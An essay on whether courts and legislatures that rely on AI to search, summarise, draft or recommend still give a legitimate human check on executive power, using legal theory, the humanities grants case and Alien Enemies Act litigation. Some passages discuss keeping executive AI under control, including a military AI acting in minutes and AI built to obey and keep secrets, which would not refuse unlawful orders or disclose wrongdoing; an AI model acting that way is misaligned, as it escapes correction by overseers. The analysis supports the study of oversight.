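# Do courts and legislatures that rely on AI still provide a legitimate human check?

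## What makes a court's or legislature's check legitimate

A court can strike down an agency's order. A legislature can cut the agency's budget, question its officials or rewrite the law it works under. Each of these is a check, a power that lets one public body stop, change or expose what another does. Courts and legislatures also use such powers to restrain powerful companies.

People on both sides of this work now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search, summarise and write text. American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), which proposes that courts and Congress use the same technology to examine agencies' decisions. People accept a check partly because they assume that someone independent has thought about the matter, and it is not obvious that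 this assumption still holds when the judge or committee relies on AI.

Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to draft several thousand refusals in a month, and the applicants sue. The court has no more judges than before, so it uses AI to sort the files, summarize each one and draft a ruling. A judge signs the drafts, nearly all of which uphold the agency.

Brazil automates the analysis of many benefit claims, and the courts where many applicants turn also use AI widely. *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (Nicolás and Sampaio, 2024) reports that the country's social security institute raised the share of claims it analyses automatically from 17% in 2022 to 36% in 2023. Some death pensions were granted in 12 hours, but automatic refusals also rose, often because of faults in the databases. Many applicants who were stuck in the queue, or expected to be, went to court. The courts have a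 backlog of around 79 million cases, one for every 2.5 citizens, and Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025) attributes their widespread use of AI to that overload. AI Justice Atlas' *Brazil*, a survey covering police, prosecutors, courts and defence lawyers, describes tools for tasks ranging from case management to drafting and decision support.

A judge's signature does not give a refused applicant an independent review if the court's software has merely repeated the agency's reading of the same faulty database. The signature still helps the agency considerably. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Louis Jaffe, who in 1965 called the availability of judicial review the necessary condition, "psychologically if not logically", of administrative power that purports to be legitimate. An approval that no one thought about would still make the agency's power seem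 legitimate, at least until the public found out.

### Three senses of legitimacy

In *Legitimacy and the Constitution*, Fallon (2005) complained that lawyers constantly use the word "legitimacy" but seldom analyse it, and separated it into three concepts.

A decision has legal legitimacy if the body that the law requires made it, following the procedure that the law requires. It has normative legitimacy, which Fallon calls moral legitimacy, if people have good moral reasons to accept it as binding even when they disagree with it. It has perceived legitimacy, which Fallon calls "sociological," if people regard it or the institution that made it as rightful, whether or not they should. An observer can report that a legal system has perceived legitimacy without endorsing the system, as Soames (2020) points out in *Originalism and Legitimacy*, but calling the system morally legitimate endorses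 it.

Legal, perceived and moral legitimacy can each exist without the others. *Author's Response* (Fallon, 2020) gives the example of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, which may have had considerable perceived legitimacy but had no moral legitimacy. In the benefits court, suppose that the judge is validly appointed, no rule forbids the use of AI, and the judge signs 3,000 drafts without reading them. The rulings may well have legal legitimacy, and if the press praises the court for clearing its backlog, they have perceived legitimacy too. But the moral case for them is weak, because a losing applicant has little reason to respect a ruling if nobody weighed the claim. If a newspaper then revealed how the court works, public acceptance could collapse in a day, although the moral case would be no weaker than before. By contrast, retired judges with no jurisdiction might hear every applicant and write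 careful opinions, which would deserve attention but bind no one.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different kinds of legitimacy. A survey of public trust measures perceived legitimacy. An appeal court's decision to uphold a judgment is evidence of legal legitimacy, but neither it nor the survey settles whether the check is normatively legitimate.

Fallon distinguishes legitimate decisions from correct ones, so on this account accuracy doesn't determine legitimacy either. Everyone will think some rulings are wrong, and no legal order has ever been perfectly just, so people need reasons to respect decisions they would not have made themselves.

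### Six elements of a legitimate check

There is no official list of what makes a check legitimate, but six elements recur: lawful authority, independence from the body under review, a hearing for those affected, personal judgment, stated reasons, and answerability. Their importance differs between courts and legislatures. Fallon traces moral legitimacy to democratic choice, just results and fair procedure. A legislature's legitimacy rests mainly on democratic choice, because voters elect its members. Many judges never face voters, so their legitimacy depends far more on fair procedure. The difference matters most when a court reviews legislation. As Katyal (2026) explains in *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, American courts generally defer to the legislature, and much of the justification for judicial review is that it protects minorities from discriminatory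 laws.

Courts and legislatures both need lawful authority to act, and a recent American case shows that a signature alone may not supply it. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal funder of scholarship, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, had given the grant descriptions to the chatbot ChatGPT, asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and adopted its answers wholesale (Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*). One answer flagged a whaling museum that hoped to create an "inclusive" experience.

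The notices terminating the humanities grants carried the signature of the endowment's chair, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. But in an email quoted by the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, the acting chair had told DOGE that many of the rationales "mischaracterized" the grants and that "it's your decision". Judge Colleen McMahon found violations of free speech and equal protection. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) also held that the terminations exceeded the government's legal powers, because DOGE officials had taken the decisive role though no statute gave them that role.

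That last holding concerns people from the wrong office, and McMahon treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own. The holding therefore does not show that a judge who signs an AI's draft loses lawful authority.

Courts and legislatures must also both be independent, but in different ways. A judge must be free of the agency and impartial between the parties. Legislators need freedom from the executive, but nobody expects them to be impartial, and party loyalty often weakens their will to use that freedom. Independence can fail even without outside control. During the Supreme Court's deliberations in *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air-pollution rules, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo cites the remark as a sign of how technical complexity defeats oversight. It also shows that unaided human judges, the usual standard of comparison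 for AI, sometimes defer to the body they are reviewing because they do not understand the issue.

Answerability is the last element that applies fully to both courts and legislatures. Judges answer for their decisions through appeals and published rulings, and legislators through elections. Either route requires outsiders to know who made the decision. In the grants case, the government tried to distance itself from the chatbot's output, but McMahon rejected this because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

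The other three elements apply more strictly to courts. A court must hear each party on that party's own case, while a legislature may hold hearings and take evidence but generally doesn't have to hear individually from everyone a statute will affect. Courts in most systems must also give reasons for their decisions. Legislatures usually don't have to give reasons for a statute, and two legislators may vote for the same bill on opposite grounds.

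It is harder to say when a legitimate check requires personal judgment, because a legislator may validly vote as a party leader asks, while a judge who let a party leader dictate a ruling would commit a grave wrong. Even judges need not work alone, since they have always used clerks, and officials throughout public life rely on advisers. McMahon's opinion offers a comparison from the executive branch. Before 2025, the endowment's chairs accepted their advisory council's grant recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trusted the peer review behind them, and McMahon described that practice as consistent with the statute. A high rate of agreement with an adviser is therefore little evidence that an official gave up personal judgment. A better test is whether the official weighed the matter and could have decided otherwise. The acting chair who wrote "it's your decision" had a view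 of the grants but evidently no power to act on it.

An official exercises independent judgment, in the sense this debate needs, when they weigh the matter personally, are free of control by the body they are checking, and could have reached a different result. The opposite is rubber-stamping, or formally approving a decision without considering it.

### Five steps of AI use

"Using AI" covers anything from finding a precedent to deciding a case, and arguments about legitimacy go wrong when the two sides have different uses in mind. The scale below ranks these uses by how much an overseer hands over to AI, from least to most. Not all of the examples describe current practice.

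| Step | What the AI does | In a court | In a legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Finds material | Finds earlier rulings on the same benefit rule | Finds payments in an agency's contracts that the budget did not authorise |
| 2. Summarise | Condenses material | Condenses the filings before a hearing | Condenses an agency's activity logs for a committee |
| 3. Draft | Writes up a result that a human has chosen | Writes the ruling after the judge decides to reject the appeal | Writes the clause after members agree to limit an agency's power |
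| 4. Recommend | Proposes the result | Proposes that the judge uphold the refusal | Reports a breach and proposes that the committee suspend funds |
| 5. Decide | Produces a result that takes effect by itself | Dismisses late appeals with no judge involved | Stops an agency's funds when monitoring software reports a breach |

Steps one to four are AI-assisted decisions, in which a human official formally decides. Step five is an automated decision. Drafting can be hard to distinguish from recommending, because a draft ruling has to end in an outcome. The use belongs at step three if the judge chose the outcome before the AI wrote anything, and at step four, as a recommendation, if the judge first saw the outcome in the draft. The benefits court in the opening example is therefore at step four, although its staff would probably describe the software as a drafting aid.

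Most proposals for judges and legislators stop short of step five. In *Judges On AI*, US District Judge Alan Albright sees a use for AI in organising material before hearings and while drafting opinions, which would leave judges more time for the contested issues. These uses are mostly at the bottom of the scale. Proposals for Congress go higher. *Rapid fire governance*, an essay on redesigning democratic institutions for advanced AI, calls for automated inspectors that watch the executive's AI systems minute by minute, and for Congress to have the power to quickly suspend payment for the computing those systems need. This is step four as long as members of Congress decide when to suspend payment. Connecting the inspectors directly to the payments would make it step five, and the essay's emphasis on speed shows why someone might be tempted to do that.

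### The oversight-lag argument and four responses

Much of the pressure to move up the scale comes from the oversight-lag argument that AI will let executives and firms act faster than courts and legislatures can review them. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) warn that fast, coordinated government action could be over before a court can issue an injunction, an order to stop. Injured people would have to seek remedies afterwards, which are harder to win against the federal government and may not repair the harm. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, describes a hypothetical military AI that answers a foreign cyber-intrusion with a counterattack within three minutes, while congressional leaders learn of it from the news later that day. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that outsiders can question, warn or publicly criticise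 most AI laboratories but cannot stop them, and that overseers need time to act while they can still change the outcome. The humanities grants show a real lag, though AI did only part of the work in that case. The notices went out over three days in April 2025, and McMahon's judgment came on 7 May 2026 (American Historical Association, 2026). By then, the periods that several of the plaintiffs' grants were meant to cover had ended.

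There are four responses to this argument, and a person can hold more than one. The first is that courts and legislatures must use AI themselves to keep pace with those they oversee. The second is that AI help is legitimate as long as a responsible official makes the decision and answers for it. The third, which is stricter, is that a human must do the judging, not just sign a machine's judgment. The fourth is that the quality of a decision matters more than who or what produced it.

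## The case that overseers must use AI to keep pace

The case for matching the executive's speed starts with the fact that a court ruling after the harm has happened can award compensation or embarrass the officials responsible, but can't prevent that harm. Even if the judges are independent, hear both sides and write every word of their own opinions, a person whom an agency has already deported or bankrupted gains little. On this argument, a check that always comes too late has no legitimacy left to protect, and it does some harm by reassuring everyone else that somebody is watching and making power it doesn't restrain look legitimate.

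Keeping AI out of the courtroom therefore means that people whose cases judges reach get patient human attention, while everyone else gets none. Critics may object that an AI-assisted judge gives each case too little independent thought, but for people whose cases would otherwise go unreached, the realistic alternative is an agency decision that no outsider ever looks at.

Rozenshtein gives reasons to expect more cases that overseers never reach. American presidents have always had more legal power than they could use. One person could not direct nearly three million employees, prosecutors never had the staff to pursue every violation, and emergencies eventually ended. These limits also reduced how much executive action courts and Congress had to review, and AI could loosen all of them. In Rozenshtein's immigration example, a single system identifies every visa overstay and generates an enforcement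 action for each one, whereas officials today have to choose which to pursue. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein guessed that case-by-case work like this, including decisions on Social Security claims and import fees, makes up about 99% of what the executive branch does by volume.

Checks inside the executive branch may weaken at the same time. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders or disclose wrongdoing. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib came to light because people inside the government spoke up. AI systems built to obey and keep secrets would by default neither refuse unlawful orders nor disclose wrongdoing, so more would depend on courts and Congress just as their workload grew.

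O'Keefe and colleagues also expect the executive to pull ahead of the other branches unless someone intervenes. It has a single chain of command and more tasks to automate, while Congress has to get hundreds of members to agree before it can act. They suggest "differential acceleration", which means deliberately advancing the AI capabilities of the other branches, especially the judiciary, to close the gap. They offer this as a research question and add that the tools must not compromise other judicial values.

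Jordan Fisher goes further in *Rapid fire governance*, a chapter of *Liberty by Design* (2025), proposing a law that would give every member of Congress AI as strong as the executive's best, and Congress as a whole as much computing power as the whole executive. Fisher would equip the legislature and the judiciary first, because the executive is already the dominant branch and would otherwise adopt AI before them and grow stronger still. Fisher also argues that Congress must be able to stop paying for the executive's computing quickly, since at AI speed a month's delay could allow the equivalent of years of democratic subversion. The proposal is much less detailed for the courts, calling for an "AI-powered judiciary" but hardly explaining what its judges would do. Fisher also warns readers that some of the chapter's ideas are bad.

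It is unclear how soon any of this will matter. Goldsmith doubted that the US government has the competence to automate itself in the next three to five years. By April 2026, 1,818 AI uses in the federal inventory, about half the total, were in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Rozenshtein agreed with Goldsmith that full automation could take a long time, but said the executive is already so strong relative to Congress that even small gains matter a lot. That seems right, and it means the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. Overseers must still want to use the capacity they get, though, and Rozenshtein observes in his lecture that Congress and the courts might come to understand AI perfectly well and still defer to the president.

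### What twenty judges can review

In a hypothetical court, twenty judges have a combined 2,000 working hours a month, and a full review of one executive action takes 4 hours. The executive takes 1,000 actions a month, so the judges can review only 500 of them. If AI prepared the files and halved the review time, the judges could review all 1,000.

The argument for matching speed is most attractive here, because every affected person now gets two hours of a judge's time, whereas previously half got four hours and the rest got nothing. The halving of hours per case is an assumption, and real gains may be smaller, but the direction of the benefit is clear enough.

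Then the executive automates too, and takes 10,000 actions a month.

| Actions per month | Help from AI | Time for a full review | Full reviews possible | Time per action if judges cover them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 4 hours | 500 | 2 hours |
| 1,000 | Prepares files | 2 hours | 1,000 | 2 hours |
| 10,000 | Prepares files | 2 hours | 1,000 | 12 minutes |

The last column is the judges' total hours divided by the number of actions, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the AI. Better software changes how much a judge can do in 12 minutes, but at 100,000 actions a month the judge has only 72 seconds for each. AI restores coverage when the number of actions is stable. If overseers promise to match whatever volume the executive produces, human time per case falls towards zero as that volume grows. The same is true for a legislative committee that tries to examine every decision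 a large company's software makes.

In 12 minutes a judge can read a summary, a proposed result, and perhaps one document that looks odd. The AI is then recommending outcomes, whatever the court calls its software, and the judge will find it hard to do more than approve them. Fisher's equal computing power doesn't solve this, because more computers don't give members of Congress more hours in the day. Hiring more judges would help. Spending two hours on each of 10,000 actions would take 200 judges, which is expensive but not absurd. But the executive could then add another 10,000 actions for the price of some more computing.

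A better reply from defenders of matching is that most actions are routine and don't need two hours of review. AI could sort them, pass the doubtful ones to a judge and let the rest go. A good sorting system might well catch more unlawful actions than judges reviewing them in order of arrival. But it would also determine whose cases reach a judge, and if it wrongly marked an action as routine, no judge would review it. Any court that relied on sorting would need a way to check the cases the system had let through.

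### Pausing first and judging afterwards

A court can be useful before it finishes its review, because it can order the government to wait. Lawyers call such an order a stay, an interim injunction or, in its most urgent American form, a temporary restraining order. Litigation in 2025 over the Alien Enemies Act tested how well these orders work when the government is moving quickly.

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the president detain and remove nationals of a hostile country during a declared war or an invasion. In March 2025 President Trump invoked it against alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. In *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia reconstructed the events of Saturday 15 March almost minute by minute.

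Five Venezuelans in detention sued at 1:12 a.m., before the government had published the president's proclamation. Judge Boasberg learned of the case at about 8:00 and at 9:40 barred the government from removing the five. That order worked, and several of the men reported that officials took them off planes. At 10:15 their lawyers asked for an emergency hearing on protecting everyone in the same position. The government wanted to wait until Monday, but Boasberg set the hearing for 5:00 that afternoon. At 5:22 he adjourned it so that the government's lawyer could find out whether removals were under way. Two planes took off during the break, at about 5:25 and 5:45. At around 6:45 Boasberg told the government to bring back anyone already in the air, and he issued a written order at 7:25. The planes flew on, and most of the passengers apparently ended up in a Salvadoran prison. A White House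 official said 137 people were removed under the Act.

Boasberg concluded that the government had apparently tried to move people faster than the court could keep up. Slow legal work explains little of why oversight lagged. Boasberg needed less than two hours to protect the five plaintiffs. In the afternoon, the court lacked information about the flights that the government had and would not share. AI might have helped a little, since the departure times in Boasberg's opinion come from flight-tracking data that software could have monitored live. An earlier and broader pause would have helped much more. An order at 11:00 a.m. freezing all removals under the Act would have come more than six hours before the first of the two planes left. But waiting was the careful choice at that hour, because the proclamation was still unpublished and the court had not yet heard argument about the wider group.

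Even an instant order works only if the government obeys it. In April 2025 Boasberg found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt, though the government denies that it violated his order. In April 2026 a divided appeals panel told him to end the inquiry, and on 29 September the full appeals court heard three hours of argument without indicating when it would rule (Associated Press, *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation*, 2026). Eighteen months after the flights, the parties were still disputing whether he could investigate. Faster research and drafting do not strengthen the contempt power, which *Brief of 204 Former Judges as Amici Curiae in Support of Respondents* (Eisen, Jonas and Kolb, 2026) calls "indispensable to the existence of a court".

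The courts did better in April. By then the Supreme Court had thrown out Boasberg's order. As Vladeck explains in *The Supreme Court's (Alien Enemies Act) Patience is Wearing Thin*, the justices held by five votes to four that detainees had to challenge their removal in the district where the government was holding them, rather than in one nationwide case. But all nine agreed that the government had to give detainees meaningful notice before removing them.

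On 17 April a trial judge in Texas declined to block removals there, and the detainees alleged that officials were handing out notices within hours. Their lawyers filed an emergency motion at 12:34 a.m. on the 18th. When the trial judge had not ruled by mid-afternoon, they went to the appeals court and the Supreme Court. That evening the government told Boasberg's court that it reserved the right to begin removals the next day. The Supreme Court blocked the removals at 11:52 p.m. Texas time.

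The justices managed this by postponing most of a court's normal work. The order on the docket of *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* is a few sentences long. It bars the removals "until further order of this Court", cites a statute and gives almost no reasons. The Court explained its reasons four weeks later, on 16 May, in its full opinion in *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025). The majority held that about 24 hours' notice, with no information on how to contest removal, was plainly inadequate, and that the trial judge's inaction for 14 hours and 28 minutes amounted to refusing an injunction. According to the ABA Journal, a court filing showed that detainees had only 12 hours to say whether they would fight removal, while their lawyers were asking for at least 30 days.

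Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that the trial judge had been working diligently, had seen only "sketchy" evidence of an imminent threat to the wider group, and had reasonably waited to hear from the government. The objection fairly describes the drawbacks of acting overnight. The majority answered that courts customarily grant interim relief on less complete evidence than a trial would need, because such relief only preserves the parties' positions. That is a good answer as long as the order really is interim and waiting does the government little harm.

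The pause protected the detainees from removal under the Act, but the case ended after sixteen months with no ruling on whether the president could use the law this way. The justices sent the case back to the federal appeals court for the region, the Fifth Circuit. On 13 August 2026 the full Fifth Circuit dismissed it because the government had deported the three plaintiffs, as ABC News reported in *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026). The government had deported them without invoking the Act, according to Law360's *Full 5th Circ. Moots Challenge Of Trump's Use Of Enemies Act*, so no live dispute remained. Faster judging might have made a difference here, but a shortage of judicial hours was probably not the main cause of the delay. Justice Brett Kavanaugh had wanted the Supreme Court to take up the legality of the removals at once in May 2025, but the majority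 chose to send the case back.

Pausing government actions for review also does harm, which is often easy to overlook in the deportation cases because the harm from not pausing was so severe. In the example of the twenty judges, if 2% of the executive's 10,000 monthly actions were unlawful, 200 would be unlawful and 9,800 lawful. If every action had to wait for a full review, the judges would need ten months with AI's help, or twenty without it, to clear one month's actions. The lawful benefit payments, permits and inspections would wait in the same queue as the unlawful actions, and another 10,000 actions would join it every month.

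So a court would have to reserve automatic pauses for actions that nobody can undo later. If 500 of the 10,000 were irreversible, the judges could spend two hours on each and still have half the month left. Matching the executive's speed would not change its incentives, but this rule would, because an agency gains nothing by acting in minutes if the action then has to wait for a judge.

### One ruling for many people

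A pause or a final ruling does more good the more people it covers. The broadest kind of order is a universal injunction, which forbids the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who never sued. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.*, which arose from challenges to President Trump's order on birthright citizenship, that such injunctions likely exceed the power Congress has given federal judges. A court may give complete relief to the plaintiffs who are entitled to sue, but generally should not go further.

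Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority in *CASA* that federal courts "do not exercise general oversight of the Executive Branch" but resolve particular disputes, in a passage quoted by SCOTUSblog. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that, without cumbersome class-action litigation, courts could no longer completely block even plainly unlawful policies. Judges have a reason to keep pace with the executive's total output only if their role is to keep the executive within the law, rather than just to settle disputes between parties. If that is their role, *CASA* has made that output harder for them to deal with.

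Plaintiffs can still seek broad relief through class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. All the justices in *CASA* accepted this route, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The group must be too large for its members to sue together, share common questions of law or fact, and have representatives whose claims are typical. Alito warned that the ruling would have little value if trial judges certified broad classes too freely. Vladeck, in *What Does the Birthright Citizenship Ruling Portend?*, adds that the Supreme Court made nationwide classes harder to certify in the early 2010s, and that states and organisations cannot act as class plaintiffs. Bernabe (2026), in *CASA, Inc. and the Future of Nationwide Injunctions*, is more hopeful for people challenging the government, and thinks the decision may have made nationwide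 relief widely available by another route.

Certifying a class takes time, which would be a serious drawback in an emergency if courts could not act sooner. In *A. A. R. P.*, an Alien Enemies Act case, the Supreme Court protected a proposed class before any court had decided whether it qualified. According to the Federalist Society, Kavanaugh's opinion in *CASA* confirms that plaintiffs may still seek preliminary relief for a class. A court can therefore step in overnight to stop the government from acting against a whole group, provided its members have enough in common to qualify as a class.

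That proviso matters a great deal. One order could protect every detainee in Texas because all of them were entitled to the same notice. But no class ruling can settle whether a particular man belonged to the gang, because that depends on facts about him.

Class rulings may become more useful when the executive automates its decisions, because a mistake in one model or prompt that decides thousands of cases can affect everyone in the same way. In the humanities grants case, where officials had asked ChatGPT the same question about every grant, Judge McMahon could rule on the terminations together. A court that finds such a fault can correct thousands of decisions in one judgment, without rushing through each one. Class rulings work less well for a system that weighs dozens of facts about each person and goes wrong for different reasons each time. A court might hear two hundred unlawful refusals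 as a single case if one faulty database caused them all, but probably not if each came from a separate misreading of someone's file.

### Checking a sample

Someone still has to find the fault. The obvious approach is to examine a random sample thoroughly and leave the rest unexamined, as auditors do with accounts too large to read in full.

Using the same invented numbers, suppose reviewers pick 300 of the 10,000 actions at random and review each one fully. If 2% of the actions are unlawful, the chance that all 300 are lawful is roughly 0.2% (0.98^300). The reviewers therefore have about a 99.8% chance of finding at least one unlawful action, and they should find about six on average. The work takes 1,200 hours, or 600 if AI halves the preparation.

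The number of actions hardly affects these odds. If the executive took 100,000 actions and 2% were still unlawful, a sample of 300 would again have about a 99.8% chance of including at least one unlawful action. With sampling, the overseer doesn't have to keep pace with the executive, and a human properly reviews each action in the sample.

However, finding six unlawful actions leaves about 194 others in force, unless the six share a cause that a class ruling can address for everyone. Sampling also tends to miss rare abuses. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were unlawful, the sample would have about a 26% chance of including any of them. If officials misused the system against a single political opponent, the chance of including that action would be 3%. Victims of rare abuses need a way to complain and a judge with time to listen.

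American courts could not run such a programme in any case, because judges have to wait for someone to sue. Sampling is a job for a legislature or for inspectors who report to it. Congress created inspectors general in 1978 to expose illegal conduct in federal agencies, but it left the executive to hire and manage them, which Fisher considers a weakness. Fisher would replace them with AI inspectors that examine everything. A more modest design would let AI sort the actions and have people review a random sample of those it had marked as harmless. If the reviewers kept finding unlawful actions in the sample, they would know that the sorting was failing and would also have evidence for a class action.

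AI still seems valuable because it lets overseers review more cases in the time they have, even though they can't match the executive's volume. If courts and inspectors share the 2,000 hours and AI prepares the files, spending two hours on each of the 500 irreversible actions takes 1,000 hours and a sample of 300 takes another 600, which leaves 400 for class rulings and complaints. Without AI, the irreversible actions alone would take all 2,000 hours, so an overseer who declined the help would have to give up either the sample or review for some of the people facing irreversible harm.

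### Actions too fast to pause

None of this helps much in Rozenshtein's military example, where an AI finishes its counterattack within three minutes. Nobody could file a motion in that time, and no judge could rule on one, even with AI. To intervene during the counterattack, a court or Congress would need its own software that could halt the operation without human approval. The person in whose name the software acted would have exercised no judgment about that counterattack.

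Alternatively, people could make the judgments beforehand. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require its approval before the executive deploys highly capable AI. A committee could then spend weeks deciding the conditions under which a system may strike, even though the strike would take seconds. Rozenshtein acknowledges that a president can veto such a law, interpret it narrowly or hide the system behind secrecy rules.

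Another possibility, raised by O'Keefe and colleagues, is to design the executive's AI to comply automatically with court orders. If such software ran a removal operation, an order like Boasberg's would halt the next departure as soon as the system received it, and judges would depend less on the goodwill of the officials in charge. Nobody yet knows how to build this reliably. Rozenshtein points out that researchers still have to work out how to train a model to follow the law, and what following the law would mean for a model. A president who expects to lose in court also has little reason to commission such a system, so Congress would probably have to make it a condition of funding.

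## The case that AI help is legitimate when a responsible official decides

A court can review more cases in the same time if AI prepares the files, but that is worth little unless the rulings are still the judges' own. Most judges who write guidance for their colleagues think AI-assisted rulings meet this condition as long as a named judge decides each case and answers for the result.

American judges have long relied on law clerks, often recent graduates, who research the law and write many first drafts. Federal appeals courts also employ staff attorneys, who work for the whole court and prepare materials for the judges in many appeals brought without a lawyer. Magistrate judges hold hearings and recommend rulings to district judges. People still accept a judgment as valid when a clerk wrote the first draft. On this view, AI is another assistant, and the judge's job is the same whether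 a person or software prepared the papers.

### What courts ask of judges who use AI

Judges in England and Wales are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name", according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). They must always read the underlying documents. The guidance accepts AI as a way to summarise long texts but advises against it for legal analysis. Judges who follow it generally don't have to disclose the research or preparation behind a judgment.

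A year later Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, under which AI will "support but not replace" judicial decisions. Rose (2026) quotes its central rule in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and "remains fully accountable". According to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*, AI may not decide the outcome of a case or replace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.

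The American federal courts adopted similar interim guidance on 31 July 2025. They never published it, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays Reuters, but a letter to Senator Charles Grassley from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) summarises it. The guidance advises judges against delegating "core judicial functions", including deciding cases, to AI, and recommends extreme caution when using it on novel legal questions. Users should independently verify everything the AI produces and are accountable for all work they do with it. They should also consider whether to disclose its use. A task force is working on further guidance.

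John Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, also argues in *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?* (2025) that AI may support a judge's decision-making, but ultimate responsibility stays with the "flesh-and-blood judge".

People can agree that the judge is responsible and still disagree about how much the AI may do. Quebec's courts also start from the principle that only judges may judge, but they limit AI use much more strictly. Their judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, and to find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess credibility, determine an outcome or draft reasons (Lee, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, 2026). The lawyer Dmitry Shniger complains in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) that the guidelines list prohibitions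 without telling judges how to use the technology properly.

In *Judging AI* (2025), Judge Xavier Rodriguez describes what proper use might look like. He recounts a trial over Texas election law with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. By a common estimate, an experienced lawyer or paralegal needs an hour to summarise 25 pages of testimony, so the transcript would take about 200 hours. Rodriguez loaded the trial record into a commercial tool called Merlin. It answered a question about kerbside voting within seconds, with links to the testimony, and he used the answer to start finding the evidence. He does not let AI draft orders that he will file, partly because a judge might become "anchored" to its answer.

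Rodriguez had also presided over the trial, so he was well placed to notice if a summary left out something important. The judge in the benefits court, who has 3,000 rulings to sign, first learns about each applicant from the software's summary. To check it properly, she has to read the file, which takes most of the time the summary was supposed to save. A rule that judges must verify everything is easy to follow when checking is much quicker than doing the work, as with a citation or a date, but when checking takes as long as the work itself, a busy court will be tempted to skip it despite the rule.

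### What the law of delegation allows

Long before AI, courts had to decide how much an official may leave to assistants, and four rulings give fairly definite tests. Suppose the benefits court's software reads a 300-page file and drafts a six-page ruling that upholds the refusal. The judge reads the draft, confirms that the cited cases exist, and signs without opening the file.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the Secretary of Agriculture's limits on their fees. The statute required a "full hearing", but the agents alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and had relied on talks with his staff. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". An examiner could take the evidence and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the Secretary had to consider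 and appraise it himself.

The judge in the benefits court fails this test because she has appraised only the draft. She would probably pass if she also read the medical reports the applicant relied on and asked whether they supported the result, even if the software had found the reports and explained how they conflicted. *Morgan* interpreted a statute about a cabinet officer, but it would be odd to expect less of a judge.

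When the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1938, the Secretary, Henry Wallace, had testified about his methods. He had "dipped into" the bulky record to get a general sense of it, read the agents' briefs and discussed proposed findings with officials. The Court was willing to assume that he understood the evidence, but it still struck down the order because officials who had argued the government's side had prepared the findings and the agents had no fair chance to answer them. An AI draft can cause the same problem without any bad intent. If the software flags a gap in the applicant's employment history that the agency never mentioned, and the applicant loses because of it, they have had no chance to respond to the point that decided their case.

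In a later ruling in the same dispute, *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court made the 1936 rule very hard to enforce. Lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened, because courts do not examine how a judge reached a decision and they owed an administrator the same respect. The Court later allowed such questions if there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. An applicant who merely suspects that the judge never opened the file will rarely be able to make that showing.

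The 1941 rule has a good justification, since without it losing parties could question every judge about how they reached their decision. But it is hard to reconcile with guidance that relies on judges' personal responsibility and leaves disclosure to them. A clerk knows whether the judge read the file, and might object or tell someone. If the only assistant is software, the judge may be the only person who knows. The electronic file could record which documents the judge opened and for how long. This would be fairly good evidence when a judge had not thought about the case, though only weak evidence that a judge had. Judges would dislike being monitored, and a court that kept such records would have to prevent the government, which is often a litigant, from obtaining them.

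*United States v. Raddatz* (1980) is the closest precedent for a judge who receives a recommended ruling. Raddatz, charged with a firearms offence, asked the court to exclude statements he had made to federal agents, who he said had promised to drop the case in return. A magistrate heard the witnesses, believed the agents and recommended rejecting the request. The district judge read the transcript, heard the lawyers and agreed, without hearing the witnesses. A narrow majority of the Supreme Court upheld this. It held that the judge had to decide the disputed points afresh but did not have to repeat the hearing, and kept full control over the result, including the power to recall witnesses. The dissenters thought that a judge who had not seen the witnesses could not fairly decide who was telling the truth.

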